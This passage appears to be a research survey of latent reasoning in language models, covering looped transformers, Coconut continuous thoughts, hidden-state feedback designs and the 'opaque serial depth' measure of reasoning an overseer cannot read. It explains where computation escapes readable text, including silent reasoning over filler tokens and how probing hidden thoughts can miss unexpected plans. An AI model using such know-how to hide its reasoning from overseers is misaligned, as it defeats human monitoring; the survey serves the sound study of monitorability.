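The scorer also tracked whether the board was right. The logarithm of the weight had a median of 7.25 for fully correct boards, 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for boards with 33. Li and colleagues had not trained it to judge boards, but it learned to because that helped the network solve puzzles. Someone reading only the filled-in board would miss this estimate, which is the kind of internal information that research on latent knowledge aims to recover. Sudoku may be an unusually favourable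 case, because a board contains everything needed to check it, whereas a stated birthplace does not.

### Knowing within b steps and at step b

When later steps can overwrite a correct answer, the number of questions that a model knows *at* step b can fall as the budget b grows, as it did for TRM after 468 layers. The number that it knows *within* b steps can never fall.

The difference is large in the table of prompt tokens. The larger Thinking model gets 45.2% of them right when only the last loop's prediction counts, and 54.5% when a correct prediction from any loop counts.

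But the second figure is too generous a measure of knowledge. By that measure, a network that output the digits 0 to 9 in turn would know every one-digit answer within ten iterations. Some of the extra 9 points may likewise come from lucky guesses that the model was right to drop. There is also no easy way to pick out the correct loop. Olszowiec and colleagues took a majority vote over all the loops, and it did not beat the best single loop in any model.

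Saying that a model knows an answer within b steps means little without a rule for choosing the step, and that rule must not use the correct answer. For Sudoku, an obvious rule is to check the board after each step and keep the first one that satisfies the rules of the game. This recovers every solution that a later update destroys. An answer about someone's birthplace can't be checked this way, so the rule has to depend on something else, such as a halting unit or how long the answer stays the same. The model's answer profile, a record of its answer at each number of iterations, preserves the evidence that any such rule would need.

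### What the output layers can read

All these results also depend on the readout. If an early loop gives a wrong answer, the model may not have worked out the right one yet, or its output layers may be unable to decode it from that loop's state, especially if they were trained only on final states.

Olszowiec and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem in looped models than in ordinary ones, because every loop ends at the same place in the network. They also found that the attention heads, the separate parts of an attention step, keep much the same roles from loop to loop. Training still matters, however. Ouro's output layer was trained to make predictions at each of the first four loops, and Huginn's closing layers were trained to read states at many different depths. A failure at an early loop is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge in these models than in one trained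 only on its last loop. For a model trained that way, researchers can fit a separate readout to each loop, as Massoli and colleagues did in their experiments on recall.

Partway through a loop, the output layer is a very poor guide to the model's final prediction. Liu and colleagues decoded the smaller base Ouro model after every layer and measured how far each prediction was from the final one, on a scale from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit. At the end of the third loop, the distance was 0.013 bits. Inside the loops, it averaged 0.57 to 0.84 bits, and it was just as large in the last loop as in the first, even though the model had done most of its computation by then.

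Subtracting Huginn's first iteration has opposite effects depending on how that iteration is read. Liu and colleagues found their best contrast for Huginn's predictions by decoding the first state into a prediction and subtracting that. When they subtracted the hidden state directly, Huginn's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 0.58 points. Most of the difference between the first and last states was left over from the random numbers Huginn starts with. The closing layers filter this out during decoding, but it remains when the state is used directly.

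## Coconut and other models that feed hidden states back to themselves

A looped model repeats its layers before it writes each token. A model can also think longer without writing by running whole forward passes that produce no text, using the hidden state from each pass as the input to the next. The best-known method of this kind is Meta's Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

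### From written steps to continuous thoughts

An ordinary model starts each pass from the embedding (the input vector) of the token it has just written. The first layer therefore receives the chosen token but not the hidden state that led to it.

Coconut uses the last layer's hidden state directly as the next input, where the embedding of a chosen token would normally go. Hao and colleagues call this state a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model into the hidden mode, and a second marker switches it back to text. They tried training a classifier to decide when the hidden phase should end, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well. In most experiments, they set the number in advance.

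A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions. In one GSM8K word problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution finds her total time in three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model first trains on the full text. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two steps and the answer. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and six replace all three. A final stage keeps the six thoughts and removes any remaining written steps from longer solutions.

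The loss counts only the text that follows the thoughts, so training favors any state that helps the model predict that text, whether or not it encodes the step it replaced. Removing the written steps gradually was essential. A model trained from the beginning with six thoughts and no written steps solved 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, fewer than a model trained to answer immediately.

### Accuracy and token counts

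Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "every wug is a blicket". In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement is true. In ProsQA, which they designed, it must decide which of two categories something belongs to, and many of the links between categories don't lead to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tokens.

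| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | ProntoQA | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 25.0 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 99.8 | 9.0 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 2.2 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 96.6 | 8.2 |
| Coconut's training, no thoughts | 21.6 | 2.3 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
| Trained on answers alone | 16.5 | 2.2 | 93.8 | 3.0 | 76.7 | 8.2 |

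Coconut's token counts appear to include its six thoughts, since they exceed those of the immediate answers by exactly six.

On GSM8K, Coconut used a third as many tokens as written reasoning but solved fewer problems. Its thoughts, the hidden states it feeds back to itself, clearly helped there, because accuracy was ten points lower when pause tokens replaced them. Pause tokens give the model extra positions at which to compute but do not return its final state to the first layer. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the same training without any thoughts came within 1.5 points of Coconut, so most of that lead came from the training schedule.

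These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that a later method, CODI, closed the gap on GSM8K, with a published score of 43.7% for GPT-2. CODI trains one model to reason in hidden states alongside another that writes its steps, and makes the two models' states more similar at a key token. In June 2026, *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* used reinforcement learning to train a model that also learns when to enter the hidden mode, and reported better results than earlier methods at similar model sizes. By November 2026, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters could solve over 90% of GSM8K after fine-tuning, and researchers were adding hidden feedback to such models to improve them on competition mathematics.

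### Several candidates in one thought

Besides claiming greater efficiency, Hao and colleagues argued that a single continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, so that the model explores many paths at once.

One ProsQA question puts a character called Alex in four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. Each leads to others, and the model has to find the chain that ends at the right one. To see what the model was considering, Hao and colleagues ended the hidden phase early and recorded the probability it gave each category of coming next in the written answer. After one hidden thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 33%. After two, "rorpus" was highest at 87%, although rorpus follows from grimpus rather than lempus.

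The early lead of "lempus" affected what the model wrote. With one thought, it wrote out a path that ended at an irrelevant category, and with two it got the answer right. The model trained to write every step reached a dead end and added a link that was not in the question. Hao and colleagues compare Coconut's behaviour to breadth-first search, which extends all open paths by one link before going deeper. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

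A vector can represent a mixture of candidates, for instance as a weighted sum of their embeddings. If the next pass replaces each candidate with the categories that follow from it, one thought extends every path by a step, whereas a written chain follows one path at a time. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, theoretical work from 2025 proved that this is a far more efficient way to find out whether one point in a network leads to another. They add that most models of this kind still do no better than models that reason in writing.

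The probabilities in the Alex example do not show whether Coconut works this way. An ordinary model also spreads probability over several words before it picks one, so 33% for "lempus" could mean that the model is extending four paths or just that it is unsure. Accuracy on ProsQA rose with the number of thoughts, but the model wrote out whatever steps the thoughts had not covered, so more thoughts also meant fewer written steps in which to make a mistake.

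### Whether the model needs its thoughts

A direct test is to remove the thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, applied Coconut's training to GPT-2 and to three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers to each ProsQA question, with and without the thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 stayed at 99.0%.

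They also decoded the intermediate states. In a model that writes its steps, the top candidate was the next link in the chain until the last step, when it was the final answer. In Coconut, the final answer was the top candidate from the start. The model had apparently found it while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought. This evidence suggests that the model knew the answer after one pass and that the six further passes contributed almost nothing.

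Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end marker early and compared the resulting answer with the one after all six thoughts. In their example problem, a man fetches 11 pails of water a day, each holding 5 litres. With zero to six thoughts, the model answered 85, 85, 55, 165, 55, 55 and 55. It first reached the correct answer, 55, after two thoughts, lost it after three, and gave it again from the fourth onwards. Looped models produce the same kind of answer profile, with loops in place of thoughts.

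On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI typically reached their final answer after half to two-thirds of their thoughts, but on ProntoQA and ProsQA they needed almost none. A model that wrote out its reasoning steps needed nearly all of them on GSM8K and ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that Coconut might use its thoughts to search when it has them, but its high score on the logic puzzles does not depend on this.

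Coconut's thoughts carry useful information when it solves arithmetic problems. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, gradually replaced the thoughts with random noise and gave the model five attempts at each GSM8K problem. It solved 39.2% of the problems at least once with intact thoughts, 38.7% with one-fifth noise and 12.6% with only noise. The model therefore needed its thoughts for most, but not all, of the problems it could solve.

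*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* found that most of the hidden computation that matters for the answer happens in the first transition after the model enters hidden mode. The number of hidden thoughts can therefore be a poor measure of how much useful computation they did, even when the thoughts are necessary.

### Readable steps in the thoughts

Hidden thoughts could contain reasoning unlike anything people would write. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for ordinary reasoning in them by passing each thought through the model's output layer and listing the ten highest-ranked tokens. In Carmen's problem, the results of the written solution's steps appeared in the right order: "30" ranked first for the second thought, "40" ranked first for the fifth, and the answer, 70, came next.

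The automated search started at the correct answer and checked whether the numbers that produce it appeared earlier, then the numbers that produce those, and so on. Numbers in the question counted as available. The search found a complete correct solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut got right and 71% of those that CODI got right. A search for five solutions taken from other problems found at least one in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI, so the lists were not so long that any solution would turn up.

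The results are less reassuring for harder problems and those the models got wrong. When Coconut answered correctly, the share of problems with a recoverable solution fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step problems. When the models answered wrongly, the correct solution appeared in 36% of cases for Coconut and 24% for CODI. Some of these thoughts may contain a correct calculation that the model failed to use, but the search can't establish this because finding a number in a thought doesn't show whether it influenced the answer. The method also requires the correct solution in advance, so an overseer could not use it to discover an unexpected plan.

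Telling correct thoughts from incorrect ones is even harder. Wang, Vu and colleagues trained models to score the thoughts and used the scores to choose among 16 attempts. The chosen attempt was right 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a single attempt, although at least one of the 16 was right for 42.6% of the problems. Correct and incorrect thoughts had nearly the same statistical properties. Anyone relying on this kind of readout would miss much of what the model could work out.

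### When mixtures do appear

The case against thoughts holding several candidates at once applies mainly to models that first learned to predict ordinary text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, and these showed signs of holding several candidates. Their thoughts divided probability between the correct next step and other possible ones. A two-layer model was right 94.5% of the time with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. With eight layers, the figures were 95.2% and 53.0%, perhaps because a deeper model can do more of the search before the first thought.

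Vector width affected accuracy more than the number of layers did. This makes sense if the thoughts are mixtures, since a wider vector can keep more candidates distinct.

A model may not use a mixture of candidate tokens even when it is deliberately given one. Soft Thinking, a training-free method, averages the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back to the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied it to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Replacing one of these averages with the embedding of its most likely token hardly changed the hidden states. But the averages were already close to single tokens. Their mean entropy was 0.18, about what two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4% would give. The test is therefore stronger evidence that Soft Thinking rarely creates a real mixture than that large models cannot use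 one.

### Writing text and carrying a state beside it

Coconut alternates between thinking and writing, while several designs from 2026 do both at every token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes feeding back both the chosen token and the hidden state that produced it. The name refers to how little information the token carries. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state is a vector of many numbers.

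Write e_t for the embedding of the latest token and h_{t−1} for the final hidden state from the previous pass. The next input is:

u_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) × σ(W_G e_t)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The multiplication works entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each entry in the transformed hidden state the model receives. If the transformed state is (4, −2) and the token produces the values (0.9, 0.1), the model receives (3.6, −0.2). The model still writes ordinary text, and the two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1% to the computation per token.

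Training is harder because each input depends on the state at the previous token, so the model would have to process a text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model in parallel two or three times, and each run uses the states from the previous one. They do this only in the last quarter of training. When they trained with at most two runs, the model became unstable if the feedback continued for longer than in training. Using three runs for 3% of the batches kept the loss steady through 30 rounds of feedback.

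Their models have 1 billion parameters. The table compares a full-bandwidth model with ordinary models, all trained to follow instructions. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a programming test. Scores are percentages, with three attempts per problem on the programming tests.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
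|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.39 | 68.08 | 70.74 | 73.09 | 70.13 |
| MATH-500 | 46.40 | 45.40 | 49.00 | 48.80 | 47.40 |
| HumanEval | 44.85 | 45.69 | 46.35 | 48.77 | 50.01 |
| MBPP | 40.28 | 40.23 | 41.36 | 42.34 | 41.93 |

The three middle columns come from the same weights, so the hidden state added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. The full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens, but repeated runs raised its computation to the equivalent of 600 billion. Its clearest advantage is therefore over the trillion-token model, which used more computation but did worse on three of the four tests.

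Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning happens in the hidden state. The effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to go back to writing everything out.

### Evidence that the carried state does the thinking

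*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) tested hidden reasoning directly in November. It added a second stream of numbers to a pretrained model with 4.2 billion parameters. Every layer can read from the stream and write to it, and the model carries it from each token to the next. The model scored 7 points higher on the 2024 AIME competition problems and 13 points higher on the 2025 ones than a model trained on the same data without the stream. Its solutions were also 9–16% shorter, though shorter solutions are only indirect evidence of hidden reasoning.

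To test this directly, Cai and colleagues trained a version of the model on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced 25–90% of the reasoning. They then gave it GSM8K problems followed only by filler and required an immediate answer. It solved 21% with no filler and 40% with 1,024 filler tokens. An ordinary model trained on the same data gained nothing from filler. The first model's gain disappeared when Cai and colleagues set the carried stream to zero at the filler tokens.

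Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered factual questions better after rows of "Let me think.", but the source of that improvement was unclear, whereas the experimenters in this study could switch the source off. They used only one training run, and the model learned to use filler only because its training required it. Models with the same stream but ordinary fine-tuning gained nothing from filler, so a model with a hidden channel will not necessarily reason silently whenever it can.

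A probe on the final layer alone could miss part of what such a model carries forward. In Cai and colleagues' model, the middle layers wrote most to the stream and the top third added almost nothing. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed back the state of one block of layers at a time in two models, and a block somewhat below the top worked best in both. They suggest that the final state is specialized for choosing the next token. Their design, which lets each layer draw on deeper layers at the previous token, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%.

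### The Recurrent Looped Transformer

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, September 2026) proposes a model whose hidden path grows with every token it reads as well as every token it writes. An encoder first processes all the known tokens in parallel, like an ordinary transformer. A decoder then goes through them in order, combining the encoder's vector for each token with its own final state from the previous token.

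If the decoder has L_D layers, the hidden path through it is t × L_D layers long after t tokens. Zhang's example has 48 encoder layers and 48 decoder layers, so each token passes through 96 layers, but the hidden path is 4,800 layers long after 100 tokens and 48,000 after 1,000. The path starts with the first word of the prompt, so a long question makes it very long before the model has written anything. An ordinary 96-layer transformer has a path of only 96 layers at that point. As with Huginn's iterations, the path's length is only an upper limit on the number of steps that contribute to an answer.

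Zhang wrote in September that gains in reasoning had yet to be established. A longer paper with the same title, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), followed in October with results for eight-layer models on small algorithmic tasks. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, two versions of the new design identified without error whether 256-bit strings had an odd number of 1s, in each of three training runs. The ordinary transformer was right half the time, which is chance level.

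Another task was to track the order of five objects as pairs of them swapped places. Training used 32 swaps. After 256 swaps, a version with four encoder and four decoder layers gave the correct order 97% of the time, while the transformer did so less than 1% of the time. Both advantages disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens left accuracy on 64-bit parity at 99% but cut accuracy on 64 swaps from 100% to 20%.

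The gains did not extend to every task. None of the eight-layer models could add numbers much longer than those in training. When each operation could rearrange all five objects in any way, accuracy stayed near chance with or without feedback. The experiments also involve no ordinary text, so they do not show that the design would make a better language model.

### Passes, words and undecided states

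In Coconut, the number of passes doesn't match the number of written tokens. On GSM8K, it ran six passes that produced no text, then wrote about two tokens. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) inserts continuous thoughts after every written token, so the length of a text is a poor guide to the number of passes used to produce it. Counting passes instead of words would solve this problem for both models.

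Counting tokens per pass would not distinguish a full-bandwidth transformer from an ordinary model, since both write one token per pass. Turning feedback on or off changes the model's answers but not this count. With feedback on, the text no longer records everything that passed from one step to the next. For this reason, the criteria for readable steps in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* exclude both Coconut and full-bandwidth transformers. Someone with the weights can still rebuild the hidden part from the text. In a small test by Wang, Cai and colleagues, three parallel passes were enough to reproduce the model's top choice at 99.9% of positions.

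In a Recurrent Looped Transformer, the wording of a question affects how much computation the model can do before it answers. Adding a paragraph of irrelevant background lengthens the hidden path. If the model answers only the longer version correctly, the extra words may have helped by allowing more computation.

A state that holds several candidates raises a different problem, because every readout discussed so far looks for one answer. Suppose Coconut keeps all four of Alex's categories open after its first thought. If the hidden phase ends there, the model has to choose before it has settled on a category, and its most likely reply is "lempus", which doesn't lead to the answer. We shouldn't conclude that the model believes lempus is the next link, or that it knows grimpus is, just because grimpus is among the candidates. At most, it knows that the next link is one of the four. A definition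 of what the model knows can accept a set of candidates as an answer, but it must also count them, because a set of all the categories in the puzzle could never be wrong.

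## Measuring hidden thinking and comparing it with written steps

An ordinary layer, a loop and a continuous thought all take time because each must wait for the result of the one before it. Counting the steps that must happen one after another could therefore give a single unit for comparing all these models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a measure in March 2026, and the AI safety group Redwood Research first published its own version in September.

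### Counting steps in a circuit

The number of layers is only a rough count of these steps, and designers can disagree about where one layer ends and the next begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into a circuit, a diagram of small operations such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or applying a function to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the number of steps is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, called the circuit's depth.

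Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the first step adds two pairs at once and the second adds their sums. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, since each step halves how many are left. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

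| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 3 |

The total is 9. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the limit on size, one could replace a very deep network with an enormous table that lists the output for every input. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the figures below are upper bounds, each from a circuit that someone worked out.

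### Depth between readable points

When a model writes out its reasoning, the total depth of its computation grows with every token, but this is not a problem for an overseer who can read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore mark certain points in the circuit as readable and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through a third. If every token of the prompt and the reply counts as readable, the longest such path in an ordinary transformer is a single forward pass, however long the reply is.

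Hand calculations give upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers, and 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 for the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 8 steps, because only four of the model's layers attend to all of it, and the number of sequential steps needed for the sums in those layers grows logarithmically with the text's length.

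The differences between types of model are much larger. In this table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in a hidden state, and C is the number of continuous thoughts.

| Type of model | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with unreadable continuous thoughts | C × L × (log T + log D) |

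In a recurrent network, a hidden path can move up to the next layer or across to the next token. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, it can make at most about 1,060 moves. Continuous thoughts also let the path return from the top layer to the bottom one, so 1,000 thoughts give a path through 60,000 layers. If a model can store hidden vectors in a permanent memory and work on them again in later conversations, L, T and D no longer limit the path's length.

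Circuit depth depends on the function a network computes, not on how software runs it. Mamba, for example, normally updates its state one token at a time, but Redwood Research points out that a parallel calculation can give the same result, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

### Redwood Research's test and formula

Any such figure depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point alone, or whether training mainly pushed the content at that point to resemble human text. Redwood Research wanted a stricter rule that a company could apply before training. Under this rule, a point is readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, and still outputs only tokens from that early training.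 The developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, and training must not send gradients back through the point, which Coconut's training does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the chain of thought too garbled to follow. Redwood Research accepts this because the measure is about architecture, and recommends testing separately whether people can follow the text.

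The two groups disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds a weighted average of token embeddings back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these averages as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. Redwood Research would not, because the model never received such averages during its training on text. After 1,000 steps of Soft Thinking, their measures of hidden thinking differ by a factor of about 1,000.

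Redwood Research and DeepMind also count operations differently. Redwood Research counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so one step can multiply two values by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU. Its bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little without its counting rules. When a company keeps its architecture secret, Redwood Research recommends stating the depth as a multiple of a known model's, using the same rules for both.

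For a standard transformer, it gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the width of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The first logarithm comes from long sums over the entries of a vector, and the second from long sums over the positions of the text. For the smallest Gemma 3, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

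For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| How the model runs | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 60 × 86 = 5,160 |
| All 60 layers run twice | 2 × 5,160 = 10,320 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 × 5,160 = 30,960 |

The last row follows Redwood Research's rule of multiplying by the number of hidden steps. Also counting the pass that turns the sixth thought into a word would raise the figure to 36,120. If the same model wrote a thousand ordinary tokens, the figure would stay at 5,160.

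Multiplying by the number of loops works only if each token's loops stay separate from the next token's. Geiping and colleagues describe a version of Huginn that saves memory by having different iterations share the stored vectors that attention reads. In that version, the first iteration at one token can use results from the last iteration at the token before. A hidden path can then run through all the iterations of every token, so its length grows with the text.

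Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. It estimates that the depth of ordinary models doubles every three to four years at the current rate of growth in training. Running such a model's layers twice would double its depth immediately.

### DiffusionGemma: one model, two depths

The choice of readable points greatly changes the result for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google released in June 2026. A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and then revises it. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together up to 48 times. After each step, it keeps the tokens it predicts with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. A person can read these tokens, but not the other information the model passes to the next step, which is an average of token embeddings for each position,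 weighted by the probabilities it has just computed.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth under both assumptions and compared it with that of Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on.

| Model | Points that count as readable | Depth, upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Written tokens | 21,235 | 1 |
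| DiffusionGemma | Written tokens and all intermediate steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Written tokens only | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last two rows describe the same network. The largest figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4. All three bounds are also somewhat too high, because the program that produced them counts a sorting operation that only speeds up the calculation.

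To find out whether the intermediate steps are readable, Engels and colleagues removed every token with a probability below 3% from the averages. The model's scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed the same. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word within ten positions in the final text. The averages therefore seem to carry mostly guesses about that text. The result was less clear when they kept the eight most probable tokens at each position, because many of these had no obvious connection to the text. Those tokens were probably noise, but the experiment could not rule out that some carried hidden information.

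In one example, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It first put in the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary for the answer, but only someone who read the intermediate steps would see it.

Another prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The model first considered two-digit answers such as 12, then settled on 9. It filled in its reasoning further down and then changed the 9 to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. An ordinary model can't revise a token once it has written it. DiffusionGemma has an answer profile over its revisions, much as a looped model has one over its loops.

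Redwood Research counts DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because the averages are not tokens from the model's original training. Redwood doubts that methods for reading hidden states can fully replace written reasoning, and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues call their own case for the lower figure, 1.1, "not airtight", and warn that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the hidden states of such models harder to read. The 1.1 figure therefore depends on how this particular model turned out. The 28.6 figure could have been calculated before training began, but it is not based on the good evidence available about what the averages contain.

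### Looping in place of writing

A depth figure shows how many hidden steps a model has room for, but not whether those steps could produce the same results as written ones. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that in principle they can. For any transformer that reads an input of fixed length and writes m tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer that gives the same result with m loops, provided that m blank tokens follow the input. The looped transformer needs a few more layers and attention heads and a slightly wider hidden state.

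In the proof, each blank stands in for one written token. A counter inside the network lets only one blank change permanently in each loop. That position takes the result from the position before it, converts it into a token within the network, and uses that token as the next input. The hidden states therefore still contain the chain of thought, and anyone who knew where to look could read it there.

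This construction saves no serial steps, since it needs one loop for each written token. It also requires far more computation. With a question of 100 tokens and 1,000 steps of reasoning, an ordinary model that stores its earlier results processes about 1,100 positions once each. The looped model processes all of them in each of 1,000 loops, or 1.1 million in total, and discards most of the results. The theorem assumes that the original model always picks its most probable token, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. Huginn gets no blank tokens when it runs for more iterations, so its failure to replace written steps on GSM8K is consistent with the theorem.

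Training finds good looped solutions to some problems. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A model with one layer, run once, got none of the sums right, while a model that looped one layer 12 times got 99.6% right, almost as many as a model with 12 separate layers. Their larger language models showed the same split between reasoning and stored facts as the Ouro experiments. A model with 12 layers looped twice solved 34.3% of mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for a model with 24 separate layers, but it answered fewer factual questions from memory (9.3% against 11.2%).

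A looped model can need fewer steps than one that writes out its reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can combine a series of n permutations in about log₂ n loops. For 64 permutations, it needs about six loops, while a written chain that adds one permutation at a time needs 63 steps.

### Parallel work and random choices

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, work out how far this advantage extends. They describe a problem as a graph of small operations, like the circuits above. A written chain can work through the graph one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of operations. A looped or continuous-thought model can do all the operations at one level of the graph together, so the number of steps grows only with the longest path through the graph. For example, adding eight numbers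 takes seven written additions but three hidden rounds.

To do this, the hidden model must be large enough to hold all the intermediate results of a level at once. The proof also allows a different network for each input length. Under these conditions, Xu and Sato compare models whose number of steps grows like (log n)ᵏ, where n is the length of the input. With suitable numerical precision, hidden steps can solve exactly the problems in the class TCᵏ. This class contains the problems that circuits of that depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, some of which take a majority vote of their inputs. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, the class for the next lower power. Hidden steps are therefore strictly more powerful here if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory.

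Xu and Sato also trained models on four tasks that divide into parallel parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a path connects two points | 80.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
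| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 43.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Finding the number of edits between two strings | 57.3 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models usually needed far fewer steps, but with 64 steps the written chains did slightly better on two of the tasks. A loop also takes more computation than a written step, because it processes the whole input again while a written step processes one new token. Xu and Sato consider the comparison fair for waiting time, since modern chips can do many calculations at once.

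Written steps have a different advantage, which comes from randomness. A language model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can make random choices in its chain of thought and use the results to estimate how many solutions a problem has. For example, a formula with 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments. If a model tries 1,000 of them at random and 250 satisfy the formula, it can estimate that about 262,000 assignments do. More refined methods also work when solutions are rare.

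Xu and Sato proved that for some counting problems, written reasoning can produce reliable estimates in a reasonable number of steps and hidden reasoning cannot. Their proof assumes that some problems of this type have fast randomized methods but no fast deterministic ones, and that the hidden steps involve no random choices. The limit might not apply to a hidden-reasoning model with its own source of random numbers. Huginn starts from random numbers, but its training encourages it to reach the same result whatever those numbers are.

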